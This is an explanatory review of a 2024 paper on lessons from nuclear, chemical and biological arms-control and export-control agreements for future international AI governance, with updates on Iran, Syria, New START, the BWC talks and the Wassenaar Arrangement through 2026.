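# The 2024 study by Wasil and co-authors of international security agreements as models for governing AI

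## What did the paper ask, and how did it look for an answer?

*Governing dual-use technologies*, a short research paper released by Wasil, Barnett and four colleagues in September 2024, asks what the designers of future agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) could learn from existing agreements about weapons and sensitive technology. It looks at five arrangements. Two have international inspectors: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have no inspectors.

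Wasil and colleagues asked what the record of older international security bodies could teach anyone trying to build one for AI. The AI agreements they hoped to inform did not yet exist, and governments had only defined risks and set voluntary standards. At the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023, more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, had acknowledged risks from the misuse of advanced AI and from systems that do not do what their makers intend. Some scholars had proposed going further, with an international body that would set standards, monitor compliance or detect unauthorised AI projects.

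The lead author, Akash Wasil, listed affiliations with Georgetown University and the ERA AI Fellowship at the University of Cambridge. Michael Gerovitch, Tom Reed and Jack William Miller were at the same fellowship, Roman Hauksson was at the University of Texas at Dallas, and Peter Barnett was independent. Wasil came to AI policy from doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania on technology for mental health care. By November 2024, when he returned to the paper's themes in the essay *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), he was a senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In 2025 he worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls for the majority staff of the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He was placed there through TechCongress, a programme that sends technologists to Congress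 and lists his placement in *Where They're Serving*.

### Terms

Wasil and co-authors chose agreements on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, because they regard advanced AI as one. Enriched uranium, for example, can fuel a power station or a bomb, and many of the chemicals that go into weapons also have ordinary industrial uses.

Verification means the methods that parties to an agreement use to check whether the others are keeping it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define it by its effect, which is to make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification should also deter violations, because a state that expects inspectors to find its secret factory has less reason to build one. *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), from the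 UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists deterrence as a purpose alongside checking compliance.

Some verification methods, such as inspections, need the other side's permission. States can also monitor each other without consent, mainly by satellite, using what diplomats call "national technical means."

Non-compliance is a state's failure to meet its obligations. Enforcement is how other states or an international body respond, from suspending a member's voting rights to imposing sanctions. Enforcement is different from verification, because a body can be good at finding violations and have almost no power to punish them.

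Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and researchers often measure its size by the total number of arithmetic operations. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to an estimate from the International AI Safety Report cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Runs of that size need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that people can count. For this reason, some proposals, which Wasil mentions in his essay, call for an agency that would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium.

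### Four questions for five agreements

Wasil and colleagues asked the same four questions about each agreement. What is its purpose? What core powers does the international body that monitors and enforces it have? How is it governed, and in particular, how do member states divide decision-making power? Has any state been suspected of not complying, and if so, how did the matter end?

The paper gives each agreement about a page and a diagram. The material comes from treaty texts, published histories, fact sheets and news reports, and the authors describe no interviews or archival work. The table shows what they found in 2024 about each agreement's type, inspections and voting. In the table, a "challenge inspection" is a short-notice inspection of one state at another's request, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a "consensus" rule lets any member block a decision.

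| Agreement | Type | Power to inspect | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | International agency, 178 member states | Inspects nuclear facilities and reports to its Board, which can go to the UN Security Council | Board of 35 states; two-thirds to choose the Director General, no other threshold given |
| START treaties | Two-party treaties, United States and Russia | Each side inspects the other and watches by satellite | Consensus of the two |
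| OPCW | International agency, 193 member states | Routine inspections and challenge inspections | Executive Council of 41 states, generally by two-thirds |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Voluntary coordination of export controls | None | Consensus |
| BWC | Treaty without an agency, 187 parties | None | No voting rule given |

Two cells in the last column are partly or wholly empty, which is a weakness in a study about governance. The gap for the IAEA matters more. In his November essay, Wasil writes that one question the team tried to answer was how the agency decides that a member has broken its obligations. The paper reports that the Board decides, but not what majority it needs. Anyone designing an AI agency would want that number, because it determines how many Board members must side with a violator to block a finding against it.

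The questions also fit some agreements better than others. The one about core powers assumes an international body in charge of monitoring and enforcement, and only the IAEA and the OPCW come close to that. The United States and Russia policed each other and met in a joint commission to settle disputes. The BWC has a support unit of three people. The question about non-compliance assumes a rule that a state can break, but Wassenaar is voluntary. One of the main complaints about Russia there is that it blocked updates to the control lists. That may be bad faith, but the consensus rule allows any member to block a decision.

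### Six lessons

From the five cases the authors drew six lessons:

1. An agreement needs strong verification, such as on-site inspections or continuous monitoring, or states will be able to cheat unseen.
2. Governing bodies tend to divide power by both geography and capability, reserving some seats for technically advanced states and others for each region of the world.
3. Verification requires openness, so an agreement has to strike a balance between transparency and the protection of commercial and state secrets.
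4. Institutions must adapt to rapid technical change, and for AI this calls for strong technical staff.
5. Agreements use benefit-sharing, which means help with the peaceful uses of a technology, to give states a reason to join and to stay.
6. Enforcement is difficult, because bodies like the IAEA and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council or on individual states to act on what they find.

The executive summary lists only the first five. Enforcement appears in the abstract and has its own passage at the end of the paper, so its omission looks like an editing slip. The paper also once calls the IAEA's Board of Governors the "Board of Generals". Many policy readers read only the summary, so they will learn about designing an agreement but not about what to do when a state breaks it, although the summary does list responses to non-compliance as a topic for future work.

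The lessons are also of different kinds. The paper calls verification essential, which is a claim about what works. Its observation that agreements use benefit-sharing to attract members describes a common practice, but doesn't by itself show that states joined because of the benefits. Here the paper cites the general literature on incentives and names the help that the OPCW offers with peaceful chemistry and the IAEA with nuclear energy. It does not identify a state that would have stayed out without such help.

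### How much the method can support

Wasil and co-authors give dual use as their one reason for choosing these cases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which coordinate export controls on nuclear goods and on chemical and biological goods respectively, would also meet that criterion. The paper does not explain why it includes the Wassenaar Arrangement but not these two groups.

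START seems to fail the test, because it limits strategic warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them, which are plainly military. An inspector who finds an undeclared missile of a limited type has found a problem, but finding a hall full of AI chips doesn't establish one, because the same chips can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one. START's good record on inspections therefore comes from an easier task than AI inspectors would face. There is still a decent case for including START, though the paper doesn't make it openly. It is the only two-party agreement of the five, and Wasil and co-authors had a possible deal between the United States and China in mind.

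For each agreement, the paper describes one breach, or two in the case of the OPCW, and says very little about successes. It mentions only in brackets that the United States and Russia resolved earlier disputes under START I through diplomacy and their joint commission. It doesn't explain how they did this, which would interest a treaty designer at least as much as how the later treaty broke down.

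Other writers put more weight on the successes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which studies four possible AI institutions, reports that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for non-compliance. It also says that the agency's first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that today's much more intrusive inspections grew out of them. If so, a modest first agreement on AI might be worth having because it could grow into a stronger one, a benefit that researchers could easily miss if they focus on breaches.

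Every agreement in the sample has a serious failure because Wasil and co-authors looked for one, so the sample cannot show which features go along with good behaviour. They nonetheless write that inspections and monitoring "have played crucial roles in their effectiveness", referring to the IAEA, the OPCW and START. They do not say how they measure effectiveness or estimate what states would have done without inspectors. Their main evidence is the contrast with the BWC, which had no verification and suffered an enormous violation. But the BWC also differs from the other agreements in its weapons, membership and period, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of verification.

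Research measuring the effects of treaties fits poorly with the paper's order of priorities. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review of 224 quantitative studies, in which they converted the outcomes to a common statistical scale. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended results. Among other treaties, including security treaties, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice within negotiators' control that showed promise of making a treaty work better. Oversight and transparency mechanisms showed no association with effectiveness. Wasil and colleagues put verification first and enforcement last, and left enforcement out of the summary.

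This result is a reason to hold the first lesson less firmly than the word "essential" suggests, but it hardly shows that inspections are useless, since a violation must be found before anyone can punish it. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes START, and it pooled security treaties with those on human rights, the environment and other fields. Oversight of a human rights treaty may involve only a committee reading governments' reports, which is very different from taking samples at a chemical plant.

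Wasil and co-authors could have used a more explicit procedure. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), a companion paper from the previous month, four of the same six authors explain that they compiled their list of ten methods by reading the literature on AI and on older fields of arms control, and by talking informally to experts. The case-study paper has no such account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later study, drew on 18 semi-structured interviews and listed its main search terms. Wasil and co-authors could also have scored their cases. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades the IAEA on six fixed dimensions, which gives readers specific judgments to dispute. The agency does well on dividing authority between levels of government and less well on giving states without nuclear weapons a say in enforcement.

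The paper's stated aim is to identify lessons that "could inform" the design of future agreements, and it does not claim to be a causal test. Most of its recommendations are qualified with "could" or "may". In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for AI and placed this one among the structured comparisons that look for common patterns across several fields. Hatz argues that such work can supply concepts, warnings and bolder policy options even when the technologies differ considerably. She also repeats the standard cautions about historical precedent, including that history offers no direct counterfactuals. More cases and better coding would have only partly solved that problem.

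The paper is fairly good as a collection of design ideas. One of its better finds is the voting rule for challenge inspections. Once a state requests an inspection, the OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it, which takes a three-quarters majority. A single objector therefore can't prevent the inspection, as it could if approval required consensus. A negotiator could borrow that rule for an AI agreement without taking a view on why states obey treaties. The paper is weaker where it claims that AI agreements "will require" robust verification. That claim needs evidence about what happens with and without verification, and five short histories of things going wrong don't provide much.

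## How do the agreements with inspectors work, and what happened when states defied them?

Much has changed under all three agreements that send inspectors since Wasil and colleagues studied them in 2024. Iran has kept the IAEA out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, the OPCW has restored Syria's vote, and New START, the last of the START treaties, has expired without a successor. In these disputes, the other members usually knew something was wrong but found it much harder to do anything about it.

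### The IAEA and Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 seats, receives the inspectors' reports. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, where every member sits, elects the other 22 for two-year terms and tries to balance the regions. The Board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or approve military action. Each UN member must then apply any sanctions at home.

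The paper leaves out the Board's voting rule, which is in the agency's statute. The Board decides most questions, including whether a state has broken its obligations, by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count and no member has a veto. Five states have a veto in the Security Council, so a state that loses the Board's vote can still be protected by an ally among those five.

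Iran began a secret nuclear weapons programme, the Amad Plan, in the late 1990s. An opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed it in 2002 after inspectors had failed to discover it. The IAEA investigated only after this exposure, and found Iran in violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015, 13 years after the exposure, Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive monitoring in a negotiated deal that gave it relief from sanctions.

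The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The Trump administration argued that the deal restricted the nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. Some critics also thought that Iran could run a secret programme despite the monitoring. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept complying at first after the withdrawal, and it began to reduce its compliance only as renewed American sanctions intensified. The inspections therefore worked in this case, and the United States abandoned the deal before Iran did. Wasil and colleagues present this as a case of Iranian non-compliance, though they later cite the American withdrawal as an example of a key nation failing to follow through.

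The 2015 deal included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party complained of serious non-performance by Iran, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. But Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, and the snapback could not make Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, apply sanctions they considered void. In October Iran declared the deal over. The three European states and the United States evidently still regard the Council's resolutions as in force. In a joint statement from September 2026, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they thanked the IAEA for verifying them.

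On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and on the same day Iran told the agency about a new uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, and the United States later joined in. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have still not seen the new plant at Isfahan. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

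For a few months access seemed to be recovering. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, signed an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on 9 September 2025 about how inspections would work after the attacks (Ahmadova, *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material*, 2025). In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had missed (IAEA, 2025). But the Board wanted more and called on Iran to report "without delay" on its enriched uranium and the bombed sites (Iran International, *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says*, 2025).

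On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The new war also included strikes on nuclear facilities. In June the Board again called on Iran to comply. Iran then gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility during the IAEA's next reporting period, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto any new sanctions. When the Council met on 27 October, Grossi again asked Iran for access. In November he told the Board that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant.

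IAEA inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% purity since the June 2025 bombing, although the agency's guidelines call for monthly checks. The agency puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms, and 60% is a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

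Iran told the IAEA in November that it would fully resume its obligations when conditions allowed, Newsday (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. It said talks on inspections could not go ahead while the US president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep its own information confidential. The four Western powers replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused Iran of "stonewalling".

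Iran's argument is self-serving, because the same silence would also hide a move towards a bomb, but treaty designers should still take part of it seriously. A state under inspection has to say where its most valuable facilities are, and in June 2025 Iran declared a plant the day before the bombing started. Nothing in the published accounts shows that the attackers used inspection data. Even so, a government that expects air strikes has an obvious reason to stop telling outsiders where its facilities are, and the Board cannot promise that nobody will attack.

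### The OPCW, Syria and an unused power

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. OPCW inspectors make routine visits and watch states destroy the stocks and factories they have declared.

On 7 July 2023, the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile, which was also the last in any member's declared stockpile. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons in 26 years. Wasil and colleagues do not mention this achievement, although their paper appeared more than a year later. The achievement covers only declared weapons, and a state can leave weapons off its list.

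Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The Executive Council can stop one only if three-quarters of all its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so. Abstaining therefore helps the state that asked for the inspection.

Wasil and colleagues count the power to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention among those that made the agreements effective, but no state is known to have used it. In his *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), the OPCW's Director-General reported that since 1997 no member had requested either a challenge inspection or an "investigation of alleged use", the convention's formal procedure for suspected attacks.

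In the first five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested a challenge inspection. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites that it linked to Syria's chemical weapons. The law article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Governments probably avoid requesting these inspections partly because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and seems to clear the accused.

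The threat of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some states from cheating. The lack of requests doesn't rule this out, because such deterrence leaves no record. But the threat works only if states believe that someone would request an inspection, and after 28 years without a request they have little reason to believe it. Many members have also neglected practical preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named an entry point for inspectors, and 107 had sent no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

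States have asked for improvised missions instead of challenge inspections. The OPCW has carried these missions out in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain, Germany and Malaysia, under the convention's general provisions and decisions by its governing bodies, and has set up a permanent Office of Special Missions to run them. States' willingness to use these missions makes them a more useful precedent than challenge inspections for designers of new agreements.

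If inspectors find a violation, the Council can ask the state to correct it. If the state doesn't, the Conference, which includes all members, can suspend some of the state's rights or recommend collective measures such as sanctions. In grave cases, the OPCW takes the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly, as NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* explains.

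Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2018 the convention's members created an Investigation and Identification Team, which could name the perpetrators of an attack as well as confirm that one had happened. Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in two of them and chlorine against a hospital in the third.

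The Executive Council responded in July 2020 by giving Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the attacks, disclose everything else it still had, and correct its original declaration. The vote was 29 to 3 with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention requires two-thirds of all 41 members for a decision of this kind, or 28 votes, so the motion passed with one to spare. It would have passed easily under the IAEA's rule, which doesn't count abstentions.

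Syria took none of the three steps. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended its rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. No member had received this penalty before, but it was light. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria kept its membership, could still attend meetings and submit documents, and had the same duties as before. Only the Security Council could have imposed heavier penalties, and Russia, Syria's military ally, used its veto there. Russia and Syria repeatedly denied that Syria had used chemical weapons, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. The matter was largely unresolved when Wasil and colleagues were writing.

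President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities received the OPCW's Director-General in Damascus two months later, and from March 2025 inspectors could visit suspected sites, take samples and interview people who had worked on the old chemical weapons programme. In its decision on *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council contrasted this cooperation with "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former regime.

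The inspectors soon found things that Assad's government had hidden. In April the OPCW (2026) reported that they had found undeclared items at a military base in January 2026, including 14 large storage containers. In May the organisation announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). A UN official, Adedeji Ebo, told the Security Council in March that more than a hundred further sites may have been involved and that inspectors had so far visited just over 20 locations (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026).

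These finds confirmed what OPCW staff had said for years, that Syria's declaration was incomplete. The staff could not prove it earlier because they had no access to the places where the evidence was. Inspections worked better for the production facilities that Syria did declare, and the OPCW (2026) has verified that all 27 were destroyed.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every required step first, but 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still open ten days earlier. The Conference had made the restoration possible in November 2025 with its decision on the *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), which let the Council take progress into account and states that it creates no precedent.

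That seems sensible. The new government was opening sites, and continuing to punish it for Assad's conduct would have given it less reason to help. The drawback is that the OPCW's first suspension ended before Syria had met the terms, and some later violator will surely cite this, regardless of the decision's wording on precedents.

There is little sign that the suspension changed anything. Syria defied the OPCW for more than three years after losing its vote and began to cooperate when its government fell. The earlier investigations were still useful because they gave inspectors a list of unanswered questions to take to Damascus and a record that prosecutors may be able to use against the people who ordered the attacks.

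Wasil and colleagues also describe US allegations that Russian forces used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The US then imposed sanctions on Russia, which also lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. By 2024, the OPCW had opened no official inspection into the allegations, because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated".

### New START

Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia sent each other data about their long-range nuclear forces and then checked it themselves, with no agency or board and no final referral to the Security Council. New START, in force from 2011, allowed each side to carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring.

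Under START I, which took effect in 1994, inspectors from one country stayed around the clock at certain facilities in the other and examined every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. New START later dropped continuous monitoring at missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest this was because the monitoring was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

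The joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts that handled complaints met in private. It decided by consensus, so either of the two parties could veto a finding against itself. The commission could settle a misunderstanding when both governments wanted the treaty to work, but it could do nothing if one of them stopped attending.

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia then refused to reschedule them. The treaty's commission last met in October 2021. Russia formally halted inspections in August 2022, although the paper's summary gives the year as 2023. In January 2023 the US State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying, the first formal American accusation under the treaty. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine.

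Russia committed this breach openly, so the United States didn't need inspections to detect it. The United States could do little except retaliate in kind, and in June 2023 it revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery systems, but neither could now verify this by inspecting the other's sites.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed one extension, which the United States and Russia had already used. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's main numerical limits voluntarily for another year. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026), two American arms control specialists, discussed reports of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months while talks began on a new treaty. Lewis thought little of the deal, saying that without verification or agreed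 definitions, "Russia can basically do whatever it wants", and the United States probably could too.

Even an honest promise to stay under a numerical limit means little without a treaty text that defines what counts. Lewis gave the example of the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that Putin can call intercontinental or intermediate-range as it suits him. Lewis also expected American submarines to go back to sea with more warheads, and believed that the navy could reverse the work that had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine.

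Six months after the treaty expired, there was no dialogue at all, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Both countries can still count silos and submarines by satellite, but they can't tell how many warheads are on each missile, which inspectors used to check.

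## What do the agreements without inspectors show?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Wassenaar Arrangement have never had inspectors. Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on the BWC to argue that verification is essential, but they get part of the treaty's history wrong, and the reasons it has no inspectors weaken their conclusion.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but left countries free to make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, also bans developing, producing, acquiring, transferring and stockpiling them. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Members must destroy any stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, and must write the ban into national law.

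Since 1987 the treaty's members have had to send each other a report by 15 April each year. It covers their laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant scientific publications and outbreaks of infectious disease. Nobody has the right to visit a laboratory and check the report. The three-person support unit handles the paperwork, and a conference every five years reviews how well the treaty is working. A member that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter through "consultation and cooperation".

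The Soviet programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and, by Wasil and colleagues' count, employed more than 50,000 people. It produced and stockpiled enormous quantities of anthrax, smallpox and other agents, and prepared some of them for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence agencies learned its extent only from the defectors Vladimir Pasechnik, who went to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who went to the United States in 1992. When Pasechnik left, the BWC had been in force for 14 years, but the annual reports had existed for only two, and the Soviet government could omit anything it wanted from them.

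### The protocol of 2001

In 1991, BWC members set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. Wasil and colleagues mistakenly write that in 2001 the United States rejected a protocol proposed by VEREX. The protocol came from the Ad Hoc Group, a later body in which governments had been negotiating since 1995, according to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, an article the paper cites. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text in late March 2001, as Brugger reported in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. The United States therefore rejected a political bargain between governments rather than a technical panel's findings.

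The paper gives two different reasons why the United States rejected the protocol. The case study cites the objection that it would not catch cheats, and the lessons cite concern about proprietary information. Ambassador Donald Mahley gave both reasons when he announced the decision in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He said the draft "will not improve our ability to verify BWC compliance" and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (International Information Programs, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, State Department release, 2001).

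Mahley treated these as two sides of one problem, most clearly when he discussed biodefence, the research that protects people against biological attack. If states could leave some biodefence sites off their declarations, a cheat could hide its work in a site it had no duty to declare, but if they had to declare everything, the risk to legitimate secrets would become "truly unbearable". Wasil and colleagues' case study quotes the first half of this dilemma as a general verdict on the protocol, so a reader can't see that changing the protocol to meet either objection would have strengthened the other.

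Mahley also explained why biology is harder to inspect than chemistry. For economic reasons, only a limited number of plants produce the chemicals that go into weapons. These chemicals are toxic and corrosive, so the plants need equipment that an inspector can recognise. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could therefore require states to declare every such plant, and an undeclared one would look suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said that the list kept changing.

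In his account, states would have declared an almost random selection of these sites under the draft, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those. Most visits would have taken place in the countries least likely to be building weapons, because most of the world's biological work is done there. Companies would also have risked exposing commercial secrets, since a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and the layout of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. A firm that used the draft's safeguards to protect such details might have looked as if it had something to hide.

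Most of the other negotiators disagreed. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that over 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision. According to International Information Programs (2001), the former US ambassador James Leonard had argued at a congressional hearing two weeks earlier that completing the protocol would make the United States safer despite its clear imperfections.

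Mahley's case is fairly persuasive against routine visits but much weaker against visits that follow a tip. The draft was also meant to provide a way to inspect suspected weapons sites, according to CBS News' *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*. An inspector who has an address from a defector doesn't need a list of every laboratory in the country. Mahley said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would fail to give useful or complete information, but he offered no evidence for this in the statement. He also complained that some states wanted to restrict investigations of disease outbreaks. He considered the power to conduct them important, so he evidently saw some value in investigating on site.

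The talks might have failed even if the United States had not rejected the protocol. Mahley quoted delegations that wanted to delete the protocol's references to confidential business information and have its members dissolve their separate export control groups. The United States and its allies were never likely to accept that.

### The talks now under way

BWC members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The decision does not change the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), so in theory the earlier negotiation could resume.

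By the end of the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. The agreement is provisional until they adopt the whole document by consensus, and Russia and Iran had raised objections at recent sessions. Export restrictions were among the hardest subjects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing split between states that want easier access to biological materials and know-how and states that want to keep the right to refuse it.

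On verification, the delegates were negotiating only what a further working group might discuss, and they agreed on almost all of the list. They still disagreed during the session about whether any eventual arrangements could be legally binding, and the United States was among those raising questions. If the talks succeed, the BWC will gain two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to organise cooperation and assistance, but it will not gain inspectors.

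The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's notice *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The group then reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

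In 1996, Wassenaar succeeded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, a stricter Cold War body that closed in 1994. It has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. They maintain two lists of goods that they agree should face export controls. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, says the Munitions List covers 22 categories of military items. The other list covers dual-use goods and technologies, such as lasers and radio equipment.

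Each Wassenaar government decides how to apply the lists and whether to allow a particular sale. Members tell each other about transfers and about certain export licences they have refused, which should make it harder for a buyer turned down by one country to buy from another. They make all decisions by consensus, including whether to admit new members. Wasil and colleagues add that Wassenaar has no formal way to expel a member, and that some members would oppose removing Russia in any case.

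Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block updates to the Wassenaar control lists, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has exported parts for weapons manufacturing to North Korea, and that some observers think it stays in Wassenaar mainly to gather intelligence. But its membership gives the other members some information about its exports.

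The paper's word "gridlock" is too strong for Wassenaar. The plenary chairs announced updated control lists in 2023 and 2024, and again in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). In 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and dropped some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Russia evidently accepts many changes and blocks particular ones.

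Other members have responded by controlling the blocked items on their own. Hogan Lovells reports that France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. These lists can differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so an exporter may face different rules in neighbouring countries that share a single market.

The European Union (EU) has since found a way to realign the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend the EU's dual-use list to match commitments that member states have accepted in export control regimes, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. As Wassenaar members, EU states undertook to control additional items uniformly, and the Commission then added those items to the EU list. The update it published in November 2025 partly addresses risks on which EU governments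 reached unanimity but the regimes could not, according to the University of Liège (2025). In September 2026 the Commission updated the list again, adding items that include chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

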